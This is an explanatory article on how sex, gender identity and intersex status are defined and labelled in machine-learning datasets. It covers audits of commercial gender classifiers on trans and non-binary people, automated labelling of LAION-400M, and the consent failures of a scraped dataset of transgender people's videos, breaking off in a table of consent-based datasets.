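# Sex, gender identity, intersex status and other sensitive categories in machine-learning datasets and labels

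## What a sex or gender label can record

Datasets about people usually have a column headed "sex" or "gender", which usually allows two values. Often nobody has written down what those values stand for. In machine learning, a hospital's risk model may take the column as an input, a photo-analysis product may be built to predict it, and a developer may use it to check whether a system works as well for women as for men.

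Leaving a sex or gender column undefined does no harm for most people, because their recorded value would be the same under any of the column's possible meanings. The value can differ for people who are transgender, non-binary or intersex, and a model trained on the column learns whichever meaning the data collector used.

Most survey questions on sex still offer only two answers. The UK Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) reviewed 101 active surveys that collect data on sex, gender identity or both. Seventy-one of the questions on sex had only "female" and "male" as answers, and six had close equivalents such as "men" and "women". Thirteen had further options, including "intersex" and "non-binary", which are answers to different questions.

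### Six meanings

*Sex assigned at birth* is the sex that a doctor, midwife or registrar records when a person is born, usually based on the external genitals.

*Sex characteristics* are a person's chromosomes, gonads (ovaries or testes), hormones and anatomy. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report by a panel of US experts for the National Institutes of Health, defines sex as a cluster of such traits. The panel adds that one person's traits may not all correspond to the same sex, and that some can change over time.

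*Legal sex* is the sex that a state recognises. In the UK, an adult can change it by obtaining a Gender Recognition Certificate. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation points out that people can change the marker on a passport, driving licence or medical record without one, so one person's documents may show different sexes. After the UK Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, government statisticians split the concept in two. The Government Statistical Service's workplan (2024, last updated October 2026) defines "biological sex" as sex at birth and "certificated sex" as sex at birth or as modified by a certificate.

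*Gender identity* is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else. *Gender expression* is how they present themselves to others through clothes, hair, voice and manner. *Perceived gender* is the gender that an observer, human or machine, infers from those signs. *Best Practices for Collecting Gender and Sex Data* (Thornton, Roy and colleagues, 2021) compares expression to a work of art, which viewers interpret and may misread.

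A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, while a cisgender person's matches it. Non-binary people have an identity that is not exclusively man or woman, so most definitions count them as transgender, though not all of them call themselves that. For this reason, the National Academies panel separates "transgender experience", which a researcher can work out from a person's answers about sex assigned at birth and current gender, from "transgender identity", which only the person can state.

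Intersex people are born with physical sex characteristics that do not fit the typical male or female pattern. interACT, a US intersex advocacy organisation, stresses that being intersex is neither a gender identity nor a form of being transgender. Many intersex people describe themselves as men or women, and nearly all have "male" or "female" on their birth certificates. Data producers still confuse these categories. For example, the Government Statistical Service reports that the statisticians who ran Scotland's 2022 census first coded "intersex" answers as a kind of trans status, then reversed this after feedback.

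Estimates of how many people are intersex differ almost a hundredfold, mainly because of disagreement over which conditions count. The National Academies give 1.7 percent. *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (Sullivan, 2025), which the UK government commissioned, gives 0.018 percent of births. The checklist that interACT suggests for health forms includes both rare conditions, such as complete androgen insensitivity, and common ones, such as polycystic ovary syndrome. Whether a dataset has too few intersex people therefore depends largely on the definition used.

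### One person in six datasets

Sam is a hypothetical American born with complete androgen insensitivity syndrome. Sam has XY chromosomes, internal testes and no uterus, but has typically female external anatomy because Sam's body does not respond to testosterone. The hospital recorded Sam as a girl. Sam is also non-binary (being intersex does not imply this), has short hair, wears suits, and holds a driver's licence marked X. The National Academies' *The Role of Measurement Context* reports that at least 18 US states allowed such markers by October 2021.

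| Dataset | Concept | Sam's entry |
|---|---|---|
| State birth register | Sex assigned at birth | Female |
| Driver's licence database | Legal marker | X |
| Genetic study | Chromosomes | XY, filed as male |
| Hospital organ inventory | Anatomy | Testes, no uterus |
| Household survey | Gender identity | Non-binary |
| Photo collection labelled by strangers | Perceived gender | Man |

None of these entries is a mistake. But if a researcher links the six files and combines the entries into one column with two values, Sam appears once as female and twice as male, for two unrelated reasons. The other three entries fit neither value. An automatic check for data errors would flag Sam's record as corrupt.

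### How labels are produced

A sex or gender label can enter a dataset in four ways. The person it describes can supply it (self-report). Someone else can pick a category based on a photograph, recording or name (annotation), in which case the label records perceived gender, whatever the column is called. A researcher can copy the label from an administrative record, in which case it reflects whatever rule the record-keeper followed. A model can also infer the label.

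Thornton and colleagues are sceptical of labels that do not come from the person being labelled. One example they give is *gender*, a package for the statistical language R that assigns "male" or "female" from historical records of first names. According to its documentation, the package cannot determine anyone's gender identity. It also cannot identify transgender people. Paid crowdworkers who guess from names and pictures bring in their own cultural assumptions.

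In practice, a column documented as self-reported can contain a good deal of guesswork. Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics agency, warns in its *Data standard for gender, sex, and variations of sex characteristics* (2021) that when one member of a household fills in a form for everyone, the answer for a flatmate is often based on perception. Interviewers may also skip the question. The campaign group Trans Safety Network (2026) quotes guidance from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that it might usually not be necessary to ask respondents their sex directly.

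Copying a label into another dataset can introduce errors that are hard to detect. UK LLC is a research service that pools data from long-running British population studies, many of which use "sex" and "gender" interchangeably. *Understanding the harmonisation of LPS sex variables* says that UK LLC treats any such question as asking about sex assigned at birth, unless a study asked about the two separately or had an option such as "Other". This is safe for nearly all participants, but a trans man who answered "male" to a question about gender will have the wrong birth sex recorded. UK LLC publishes its mapping, so users can see the assumption, but they cannot tell which records are wrong because of it.

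### What labels are for

Machine learning puts the finished label to four uses:

- As an *input feature*, it helps a model predict something else, such as the risk of a disease.
- As a *prediction target*, it is the thing the model tries to guess.
- As a *balancing variable*, it lets a developer make sure that a sample contains enough women, or give more weight to groups with too few members.
- As a *group in a fairness test*, it lets an auditor compare a system's error rates for different people.

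The damage from a wrong or missing label depends on how the label is used. A few errors barely affect the balance of a large sample. But if the column has no value for a group, a fairness test will have no error rate for that group, and a system that works badly for its members can still pass.

The meaning of a sex or gender label is most often unclear when the label is the prediction target. In *Fairness Through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) examine automatic gender recognition, software that classifies people from their faces. Most such systems output "male" or "female", words for sex, and vendors typically do not document whether they mean sex or gender identity. Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that facial features correlate at best with sex, and that no feature of a face can establish how someone identifies. Even so, a guess from appearance will match identity most of the time,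 because most people are cisgender and dress as others expect. The errors fall mainly on trans, non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and a high average accuracy can hide these errors.

### Matching the concept to the use

An economist studying whether landlords turn women away at the door needs data on perceived gender, because landlords react to what they see. A stranger's guess may measure this better than the tenant's own answer. Writing to the same tenant requires their gender identity, or more simply their title and pronouns. A screening reminder depends on anatomy. Thornton and colleagues observe that cisgender women, transgender women and transgender men may all need breast cancer screening. A clinic that asks only for gender identity will miss the trans men, and one that asks only for sex assigned at birth will probably miss the trans women.

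Thornton and colleagues base three steps on this point: identify which information the study needs, ask for it in language that respects the people answering, and protect both the data and the participants. The first step is the most important. A researcher who expects sex to matter should identify the mechanism and ask about that. In a prostate cancer study, for example, the researcher would ask whether the patient has, or has ever had, a prostate.

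One of the paper's cases comes from Thornton's own work on a model to predict drug-resistant epilepsy. The patient data, collected years earlier, included sex, marked male or female without explanation, and whether seizures varied with the menstrual cycle. The two variables overlapped, since only people who menstruate can have seizures that vary with the cycle. Thornton first combined them into a single variable with three levels, and later concluded that the sex column had never captured the relevant fact. For future studies, the paper recommends asking for gender identity and whether the patient regularly menstruates. Those questions would correctly classify both a trans man who menstruates and a cisgender woman who has had a hysterectomy.

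The advice is persuasive for that study but carries a risk. If sex affected the drug response in some other way, such as through body size, the two new questions would miss information that the crude column captured. People also do not always know the facts about their own bodies. Thornton and colleagues mention adults who were never told of surgery they had in infancy. The paper also relies on cases and does not test whether the proposed questions yield better data.

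Laboratory work provides a stronger example, because the label "female" was clearly too coarse. *Sex Contextualism* (Richardson, 2022) recounts how researchers in Alabama found that female mice resisted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without treatment. When they repeated the experiment, the untreated females all succumbed. The first group had happened to be at the stage of their reproductive cycle when oestrogen peaks, and the second at a stage when it is low. The label "female" was correct for every animal but omitted the cycle stage, which the study needed to record. Richardson counts at least four relevant groups: females at each of the two stages, females past reproductive age, and males.

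Some records need to cover several concepts. For healthcare providers, interACT recommends an inventory of the patient's organs, separate questions on gender and intersex status, and a male-or-female field used only for insurance billing.

### The options

A researcher who knows what the label is for has five main options.

- *Ask*: let people describe themselves, ideally with an explanation of why the question is there.
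- *Infer*: estimate the label from a name, a face or other data when nobody has asked.
- *Merge*: fold small or ambiguous categories into larger ones so that the numbers support an analysis.
- *Exclude*: drop the records that do not fit the chosen categories.
- *Do not record*: leave the category out of the dataset.

To identify transgender people, both Thornton and colleagues and the National Academies favour a two-step method that asks about sex assigned at birth and then about current gender identity. The questions can still be badly worded, as happened in the 2021 census of England and Wales. Merging answers can also change a label's meaning without changing its name. For example, Stats NZ codes the answer "trans man" as "male", which is right for a gender column but would be wrong for one that records birth sex.

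Leaving the category out protects privacy, which matters most in small studies, where a rare combination of details can identify a patient. But it also makes unequal treatment impossible to measure.

### Race, disability and sexual orientation

What others record about a person's race or ethnicity can also differ from what that person would say. Thornton and colleagues note that respondents to the US census could not choose their own race until 1960. Someone else still has to report a person's race on a death certificate, and the National Academies cite an evaluation in which more than 40 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives had the wrong race on the record. UK statisticians now recommend that people choose their own ethnic group, because ethnicity means something different to each person. US identity documents no longer show race, because showing it made segregation easier, but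 most still carry a sex marker that a researcher can copy.

The UK standard for disability combines one set of questions about long-lasting health conditions with another about whether those conditions restrict a person's activities, according to the Government Statistical Service. It does not rely on whether people call themselves disabled. The label is calculated from both sets of answers and can change as a person's condition changes.

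Sexual orientation has three parts: identity, attraction and behaviour. These can differ within one person, and the National Academies panel gives the example of a woman who is attracted to men and identifies as lesbian. Official files rarely record any of the three, so researchers have to ask people or infer the information. Orientation is usually defined relative to a person's own gender, so an error in the gender label can also make the orientation label wrong.

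EU and UK law gives stricter protection to special category data, which includes data about health (and so disability), ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Sex on its own is not special category data, but the Office for Statistics Regulation warns that information about someone's transgender status may be.

### Which category should be the default?

People who accept that sex and gender identity are distinct still disagree about which of them a general-purpose form should collect first.

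The National Academies panel recommended that the National Institutes of Health collect gender by default, and add sex only where bodily traits are relevant. One reason is accuracy, since most surveys study social life and the panel considers gender more informative than biology for monitoring discrimination. Another is autonomy, the principle that people should describe themselves. Stats NZ adopted "gender by default" in 2021 on similar grounds, but told agencies to collect gender only where there is a clear need.

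Sullivan, a professor at University College London, takes the opposite view that public bodies should record sex by default, meaning sex at birth, and treat gender identity as a separate question also worth asking. Sullivan argues that sex at birth stays constant when laws and documents change, so figures from different decades and countries remain comparable. A hybrid question collects sex from most respondents and gender identity from a few, so analysts cannot separate the effects of the two. Sullivan also rejects the phrase "sex assigned at birth", arguing that sex is determined at conception and only observed later. Critics of Sullivan's review warned in the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) that its proposals could lower the quality of research and threaten the rights of trans people.

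A third view is that there should be no general default. Richardson argues this for laboratory biology, where "sex" may mean a hormone level in one experiment and a chromosome in another. The Office for Statistics Regulation likewise lets the producers of each set of statistics choose according to what their users need.

The disagreement is partly about what sex is. Sullivan's default is easy to apply and stable if sex is a single fact that birth records nearly always capture, but if sex is a cluster of traits, the birth record is a proxy for whichever trait matters. Philosophers have not settled this. Meynell (2026), in *Are There Two Sexes?*, concludes that the idea of exactly two human sexes is false, while Watkins describes continuing disagreement over how to define sex and takes seriously the proposal to abandon the concept. The practical question depends less on the philosophy than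 it may seem, because even a proxy works well for most people and Sullivan's point about comparability still holds. The proxy works badly for the people in Thornton's examples, whose bodies a birth record does not describe.

The third view fits machine learning best when a developer builds a dataset for one task. It is less helpful for large collections meant for reuse by strangers, because whoever assembles them cannot know the purpose in advance. Collecting both sex assigned at birth and gender identity would meet the main demand of each camp. But the two answers together reveal who is transgender, which neither does alone, so a data leak would put at risk the same people the extra question is meant to make visible.

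## Image datasets labelled by appearance, and how face classifiers treat transgender people

People who build image datasets now take many of their photographs from the web, usually without contacting the people in them. Any gender column in such a dataset records perceived gender, which an annotator (often a paid crowdworker) or a model chose for each picture from a fixed list.

An annotator who can pick only "male" or "female" has to pick one of them for a non-binary person, and later users of the dataset cannot tell which labels were chosen this way. A classifier trained on the labels learns to predict what the annotators would have picked, and developers may then use it to label more datasets.

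### What dataset makers document

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, the field that produces these classifiers. The papers were published between 1995 and 2017 in seven highly cited venues. Keyes checked each for three assumptions: there are only two genders, a person's gender cannot change, and physical features reveal it. Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people* reports that more than 90 percent of the papers treated gender as binary, more than 70 percent treated it as unchangeable, and more than 80 percent of those mainly about gender recognition treated it as purely physical.

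If a dataset treats gender as unchangeable by storing one gender per person, photographs of a trans woman from before and after her transition all get the same label, which will not match her appearance in some of them.

Keyes chose the venues by how often other researchers cite them, so less prominent work may differ, but Keyes thought this unlikely to change the result because the papers were so uniform. Keyes also found 12 human-computer interaction papers that used gender recognition as a research tool, for example to study social media. These papers made similar assumptions about gender and did not discuss the software's problems.

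The datasets themselves are no better documented. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) listed the databases mentioned in 277 recent papers on face analysis and studied the documentation of 92 image databases. Thirty-three of these had labels for every image. All 33 labelled gender, and 15 also labelled race. Only four of the 33 came with an explanation of how their makers had defined or assigned the gender labels.

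For race, six of the 15 databases included an explanation, and the categories varied widely. One database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". Gender nearly always had the same two values. Dataset makers seem to have thought race needed some explanation but gender was obvious.

Three crowdworkers looked at each picture in PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, and a label was kept only if all three agreed. The dataset's gender labels were "male" and "attractive woman", with no plain "female". For Family101, crowdworkers found pictures of the members of celebrity families, with labels such as "son" and "mother". IBM's Diversity in Faces combined crowdworkers' answers with a software estimate between 0 and 1, and its makers acknowledged that a binary gender system was a limitation.

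The fourth database, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains photographs of members of parliament. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built it and inferred each politician's gender from their name, title and photograph. In 2018 they used it to show that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Quaresmini and Zanotti give the extremes as 34.7 percent and 0.8 percent. Inferred labels are right for most people, so they were accurate enough to reveal a gap that large. But the labels did not identify any trans politicians, so the benchmark could not show how the classifiers treated them.

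### Labelling 200 million people by machine

LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million images and captions from the web, which developers use to train image models. It came without gender labels. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, added them in four steps:

1. A detection model drew a box around each person it found, 276,824,258 in all. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic labels for very small figures agreed too rarely with human judgements. That left 199,931,986.
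2. Three vision-language models (models that take both images and text) each labelled a sample of three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". "Mixed" meant that the box contained people of different genders.
3. The team selected 100,000 boxes, 25,000 for each label, on which all three models agreed. For about a quarter of the "mixed" boxes, agreement between two was enough. They used most of these boxes to train a smaller classifier.
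4. The smaller classifier labelled every remaining box.

No human chose the training labels, but two people checked the results on 648 images. They never labelled someone male whom the classifier had labelled female, or the reverse. The disagreements were over people the checkers considered "unclear" or whether to call a box "mixed". The classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

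The classifier was right on 97.2 percent of the test images, but these came from the same 100,000 boxes, so they showed only people on whom three models had already agreed. People with an ambiguous appearance were less likely to be included. Accuracy was 95 percent on Phase and 90 percent on FACET, two datasets with human labels. The team inspected the disagreements on FACET and concluded that some of the human labels were probably wrong. That may be true, but it can't be checked from the photographs, because more viewers would only add their own perceptions and nobody can ask the people shown.

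The "unclear" label does not solve this problem either. The team defined it for boxes where no person was visible or signs of gender were absent, so a clearly visible androgynous person gets the same label as a blurred figure in the background.

Girrbach and colleagues give two reasons for keeping to binary perceived gender. The first is that non-binary people have no particular appearance. To label someone non-binary from a photograph, an annotator would have to interpret unconventional clothes and hair, and such interpretations depend on culture. The second, practical reason is that current models rarely use the label "nonbinary", and human annotators chose it for less than 1 percent of people in FACET.

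The team acknowledges that its labels could lead later developers to treat temporary social norms as objective fact, that systems using such labels can misgender people, and that the binary scheme contributes to erasing non-binary people from AI datasets. It recommends that future collections ask people to identify themselves. It releases the gender and race labels only on request, for research on bias, and prohibits uses such as surveillance and commercial profiling.

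The team wanted to know how much of a model's gender bias comes from its training images. Perceived gender was the right concept for that question, because a model trained on these images learns from what people look like and what the captions say, and has no access to anyone's identity. About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent women, and men appeared with crime-related words 57 percent more often than their share of the dataset would predict. The team then compared how often words such as "sailor" appeared with pictures of men or women and how strongly trained models associated the same words with each gender. A straight-line relationship between the two accounted for roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' bias.

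### The model that almost never chose "nonbinary"

The evidence that models rarely use the label comes from the same team's study of image generators, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote 3,217 prompts that did not mention gender, such as "a person" doing an everyday activity, and had five generators produce 200 pictures for each prompt. They then used InternVL2-8B, an openly available vision-language model, to label the people in the pictures as "female", "male" or "unclear".

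The team repeated the labelling with "nonbinary" as a fourth option. The model gave that label to 332 of 5,675,715 boxes, or about one in 17,000.

The result shows that an automatic labeller may not assign every label on its list, so a developer who adds "nonbinary" to make a dataset more inclusive could still end up with a column that is binary in practice.

The 332 boxes cannot be used to calculate an error rate or to estimate how many non-binary people appear in real photographs. The people in the pictures do not exist, so they have no gender identity for the model to get wrong, and none of the prompts asked for a non-binary person.

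The count also does not show which model was responsible. The generators may have drawn almost nobody whom a viewer would consider non-binary, or the labeller may have failed to choose the option when a human would have. The team thinks both happen. They also checked a sample of the 302,829 pictures in which the labeller found nobody of clear gender. They saw hidden faces, blurred figures, infants and non-human creatures, but found nobody who looked non-binary. This partly supports the first explanation. Testing the second would require pictures that human viewers had already labelled non-binary.

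Using this result to justify a binary dataset is also somewhat circular. Models learn to label people from existing data, which rarely contains the label "nonbinary". If researchers leave the label out because models do not use it, the next models will have just as few examples to learn from.

### The 2019 audit

All the accuracy figures so far compare a classifier with somebody's perception. *How Computers See Gender*, a 2019 audit by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, instead compared commercial classifiers with what people had written about themselves. It describes the products of that time.

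They first reviewed ten services that analyse or label images, using the documentation, marketing material and their own tests. Eight had a gender classifier, while Google and the Bulgarian company Imagga had none. All eight classifiers returned one of two values. Seven used "male" and "female" or the initials, and Clarifai, a small US company, called its field "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine".

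Five of the eight also returned a score for how likely the answer was to be correct. Clarifai gave one photograph of a young woman beside a statue a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A developer who stored only the label would record this near tie the same way as a confident classification. Microsoft and two other companies returned no score, so their customers could not have seen a near tie.

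The second part of the study required photographs of people who had described their own gender. The researchers asked seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts for gender terms and chose seven that Instagram users often added to their posts as hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender (having no gender). They took pictures from Instagram's feed of recent posts because its feed of top posts favours celebrities. They kept 350 clear, unfiltered photographs per hashtag, 2,450 in total, each showing a single face that was at least three-quarters visible.

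They tested five services on these photographs, but Google's had no gender classifier. For the other four, they counted "male" (or Clarifai's equivalent) as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The table shows the true positive rate, which is the percentage of photographs under each hashtag that received the correct value.

| Service | #man | #transman | #woman | #transwoman |
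|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.4 | 61.7 | 99.4 | 90.6 |
| Clarifai | 98.3 | 76.0 | 95.1 | 77.4 |
| IBM | 97.4 | 71.4 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| Microsoft | 99.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| Average | 97.6 | 70.5 | 98.3 | 87.3 |

The four services together misclassified #transman photographs 413 times in 1,400 attempts, compared with 33 times in 1,400 for #man. The paper describes Microsoft as the most accurate service for trans men, but its figures put Clarifai first. The order is uncertain anyway, because a rate near 70 percent measured on 350 photographs has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That margin is much too small to explain the average gap of 27 points between #man and #transman.

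The services made different kinds of errors. Amazon did much better on trans women than on trans men, while Clarifai did about equally badly on both. Amazon was also more accurate on #woman than on #man, and Clarifai was more accurate on #man, so part of the difference may be that Amazon's classifier returned "female" more readily. The paper suggests that the companies' training data contained few trans people and too narrow a range of men. This is plausible, but the researchers could not inspect the data.

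The other three hashtags, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, covered 1,050 photographs. The paper reports 0 percent accuracy for these, a figure deduced without scoring any pictures, because a classifier that can answer only "male" or "female" has no correct answer to give. More training data would not raise this figure unless the company also changed the list of possible answers.

### What the posts add

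The researchers also compared the photos' captions with the results. One genderqueer person had written in capitals that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", and every service with a gender classifier returned "female". A trans woman wrote that she had spent an hour getting ready and someone in a shop still called her "sir". Microsoft, IBM and Clarifai misgendered her too. The researchers paraphrased such captions so that nobody could find the posts by searching for the original wording.

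Some services also attach descriptive labels to images, such as "beard" or "person", and the researchers examined these for 100 posts per hashtag. The labels are not mutually exclusive, so one picture could get both "man" and "woman". They were less rigid than the gender classifiers but far from neutral. The services often used feminine versions of ordinary words, such as "actress", and rarely did the equivalent for men. None of the labels identified anyone as a trans man.

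The paper suggests that developers could replace gender classification with labels for visible features. A cosmetics company, for instance, may care more about whether someone wears makeup than about their gender, and a makeup label would include customers of every gender. This works when the developer needs to know about the feature itself, but it does not help an auditor who needs to compare error rates for men and women.

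### How far to trust the figures

The audit treats hashtags as the correct labels. They are closer to self-report than an annotator's guess, but they describe a post rather than answer a question about gender. Many posts had more than one of the seven hashtags. Someone who uses #transman may also be non-binary, so "male" may be wrong for them. The authors acknowledge that they had to assume trans men belong under "male" and trans women under "female".

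Some of the people under the hashtag #man may be trans, since many trans men call themselves men. If so, and if the classifiers made more errors on them, the true gap between cisgender and trans men was larger than the table shows.

The selection of people could have the opposite effect. A trans man whom strangers always take for a cisgender man may prefer not to post under #transman. If so, the photographs over-represent trans men whose appearance is less conventional, and the error rate for trans men in general would be lower than in the audit. The audit also used pictures chosen for their clarity, which should be easier to classify than images from a shop's camera. It did not break the results down by skin tone, so it cannot show whether the errors were worse for trans people of colour.

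These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap, which appeared in all four services.

### What has changed since

At least two of the four gender classifiers audited in 2019, Microsoft's and IBM's, are no longer available to the public (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, *Face the Facts*, 2024). In that audit, Microsoft's had the best results for #man and #woman, and IBM's for #transwoman. Amazon's Rekognition still offered gender classification when Owens and colleagues tested it between December 2022 and May 2023. They also tested Face++, Kairos and DeepFace, and all four systems still returned only two genders.

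Owens and colleagues tested the systems on 1,492 photographs, taken from psychology databases, of people who had stated their own gender and race. Every system was least accurate on Black women. DeepFace classified about 20 percent of them correctly, while Kairos correctly classified 164 of 180 Black women and 145 of 151 Black men.

The test shows that the racial gap persisted in some products, but it does not update the findings on trans people, because the databases recorded only "woman" or "man" and not who was trans. The 2019 audit cannot be rerun on the same pictures, since the researchers destroyed them to protect the people shown. Its percentages are therefore historical and should not be quoted as the error rates of current products.

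Developers can also now classify gender without buying a dedicated product. InternVL2-8B, the model from the image-generator study, matched human labels on 228 of 229 photographs in one test, and the researchers who labelled LAION-400M trained their own classifier with the help of open models. Anyone with a general-purpose vision model can therefore still build a gender classifier after a company withdraws its own.

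### Is it enough to say "perceived gender"?

Developers can answer much of this criticism by saying that their software reports only perceived gender. On this view, labelling a trans man "female" describes his appearance, not his gender identity.

This defends the LAION-400M labels well, because the team says plainly what the labels mean, reports statistics about groups, and studies models that learn from appearance. It works less well for the services in the 2019 audit, because only Clarifai's field name referred to appearance. A customer who received "male" or "female" from the others had little reason to read it as an observer's impression.

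The audit also did not establish whether the services' labels matched how people perceived the subjects, since it did not include human classifications of the same photographs. Some of the errors probably match people's. In a 2024 survey by Jacobsen and colleagues, which Quaresmini and Zanotti cite, 25 percent of trans people with a binary gender said that others misgendered them daily, as did 59 percent of non-binary people. But Amazon's service labelled a shirtless trans man with scars from chest surgery "female", while the other services labelled him "male". Amazon's label may have matched neither his identity nor most people's perception of him.

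The defence that a label records only perceived gender fails when a system uses appearance to decide who gets something. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket machines in Berlin that used gender recognition in 2019 to give women a discount for International Women's Day. The discount was for all women, but a trans woman whom the machine classified as a man would have paid more.

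Keyes describes a more serious research proposal for a system that would raise an alarm when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom or changing room. At the error rates found in the 2019 audit, such a system would raise false alarms about trans people far more often than about others.

### Letting people correct the classifier

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting the person in the photograph correct the classifier's result. They take no position on whether gender recognition should exist, but think a ban would be hard to achieve and look for a way to reduce the harm. In their method, "Fairness through Feedback", the software classifies a user's photograph and shows the result. The user then has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary", which replaces the prediction. If the user types nothing or anything else, the prediction stands.

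The five-second limit is a weakness because the system treats no answer as confirmation. A user who reads slowly, looks away or does not want to discuss their gender with an app will keep the machine's label. The resulting data would mix guesses with real answers. A developer could avoid this by storing "no answer" as a separate value.

The classifier also learns from photographs labelled only "male" or "female", so at first it would be wrong about every non-binary user. Quaresmini and Zanotti expect it to improve as users agree to share their photographs and corrections, with an update perhaps once a year. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their view that no facial feature can establish how someone identifies. More photographs of non-binary people will not help much if they have no common appearance. When Quaresmini and Zanotti published the proposal in July 2025, they had only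 a prototype for internal evaluation.

They would also bar gender recognition, even with corrections, from deciding who can use a service or receive an advantage, which would rule out the Berlin ticket machines. An online clothes shop could still use it to choose which section to show first. The restriction also addresses the worry that people might lie, since a false answer would gain them nothing.

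One of their examples is Giggle, an Australian app for women only. According to press reports they cite, its software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but a person later reviewed her photograph, decided she was a man and blocked her. She sued. Human review was not a safeguard in this case, because the reviewer made the error. A rule that the user's own answer is final would have prevented it.

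Quaresmini and Zanotti themselves raise the obvious objection that if the user has to confirm the answer, the developer could simply ask. An app that can display a guess and wait for a correction can just as easily display a question, without first showing anyone a wrong answer. The method also works only when the person is present, most realistically on a phone. The people in LAION-400M will probably never see the labels that a classifier gave them. A photograph collection can include people's own answers only if its makers ask for them when they collect the pictures.

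## Photographs with self-reported labels, collected with and without consent

Some transgender people post pictures or videos of themselves and say in the post that they are trans. A researcher who copies these posts gets self-reported labels without asking the people for anything. It costs more to recruit people, pay them, and ask for both the picture and the label.

### The HRT Transgender dataset

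In the early 2010s, a group at the University of North Carolina Wilmington led by the computer scientist Karl Ricanek collected YouTube videos of 38 people on hormone replacement therapy (HRT). The videos were "transition timelines", in which people show and describe how their bodies change over a year or more of treatment, largely to help other trans people. The group split the videos into single frames. Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert (2014), in *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation*, report more than 1.2 million face images, covering periods of several months to three years. Some news reports give a far lower figure. For example, Kayser-Bril, in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*, gives about 10,000.

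Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Hormones can change a face enough to cause errors, and the group wanted software that would still recognize the person. Ricanek said he worried that a terrorist might take hormones to get past face recognition at a border, a scenario Privacy International considers unlikely.

Ricanek told journalists in 2017 that the videos in the dataset had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, and that the team had contacted the people who made them. He said the team had sent other researchers only links to the videos, and had stopped sending even those in 2014. According to Biometric Update's *Prominent facial recognition researcher scraped videos of trans people*, he said he had tried to get consent but had not reached everyone. The people he did not reach stayed in the dataset, so even by this account the team did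 not require consent before including someone.

### What the audit found

Os Keyes, who reviewed the gender-recognition papers discussed earlier, worked with Jeanie Austin of the San Francisco Public Library to check this account. Their paper *Feeling fixes* (2022) describes how they followed the dataset's video links and obtained about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017 under North Carolina's public records law.

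All the videos they could identify had YouTube's standard licence rather than a Creative Commons one, and the standard licence at the time prohibited redistribution outside YouTube. The emails contained no evidence that the team had contacted the people in the videos, some of whom had written to complain that nobody had told them. In 2015 team member Gayathri Mahalingam wrote to an outside researcher that the team had compiled the dataset "without the subject's written concern", presumably meaning consent.

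The team had shared more than links. Earlier in 2015, Mahalingam asked Ricanek whether she could send someone cropped images, because 13 of the videos had gone offline and the team could not share them without permission. Ricanek told her to go ahead. As late as April 2021, the dataset's web address still led to a Dropbox folder that contained the full videos and had no password.

Researchers who wanted the data had to complete a release agreement. The records contained 16 requests from 15 institutions in seven countries, all of which the team had approved. Some applicants worked in marketing or business studies. One applicant was a PhD student who later became a professor and gave the dataset to his own students. A Norwegian project used the dataset without applying, and Keyes and Austin presume that a collaborator in India passed it on. The few recipients who answered Keyes and Austin's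 questions said Ricanek had never asked them to destroy their copies.

The university's ethics board had no record of the project because the university had not considered it eligible for review. Its rules require researchers to submit a project if they can identify an individual from the data, even when the data are public.

Ricanek did not answer the auditors' questions. The team said it had collected the videos in 2011 and 2012, but the university had kept only fragments of its emails from before 2014, so messages to the people in the videos may have existed and been lost. Lost emails cannot explain the open folder or the decision to share images from videos that were no longer online.

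Keyes and Austin decided they should notify the people in the dataset, which meant identifying them. They reconstructed 29 videos and their makers' profiles from links almost ten years old, using web archives for deleted pages. In 17 cases they also found a name, an email address or another social media account. Anyone else with the links could have traced the same people for worse reasons. Keyes and Austin wrote to seven people and received no replies.

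Deleting the folder would not have removed every picture either, because later papers had printed example frames from the videos showing people before and after treatment. When one person asked to have their images removed from publications, Ricanek acknowledged that this was difficult.

### Paying people and asking them

Meta and Sony have since built datasets from people who agreed to take part. Meta's two datasets consist of short videos. It released the first, Casual Conversations, in 2021, when the company was still called Facebook, and a second version in 2023. Sony AI released a dataset of photographs, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025, with an article in *Nature*. All three datasets are for testing whether existing systems work equally well for different groups.

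| Dataset | People | Where | Gender options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | 3,011 | Five US cities | Male; Female; Other; N/A |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 | Seven countries | Cis man; cis woman; transgender man; transgender woman; non-binary; not stated above (free text); preferred not to say |
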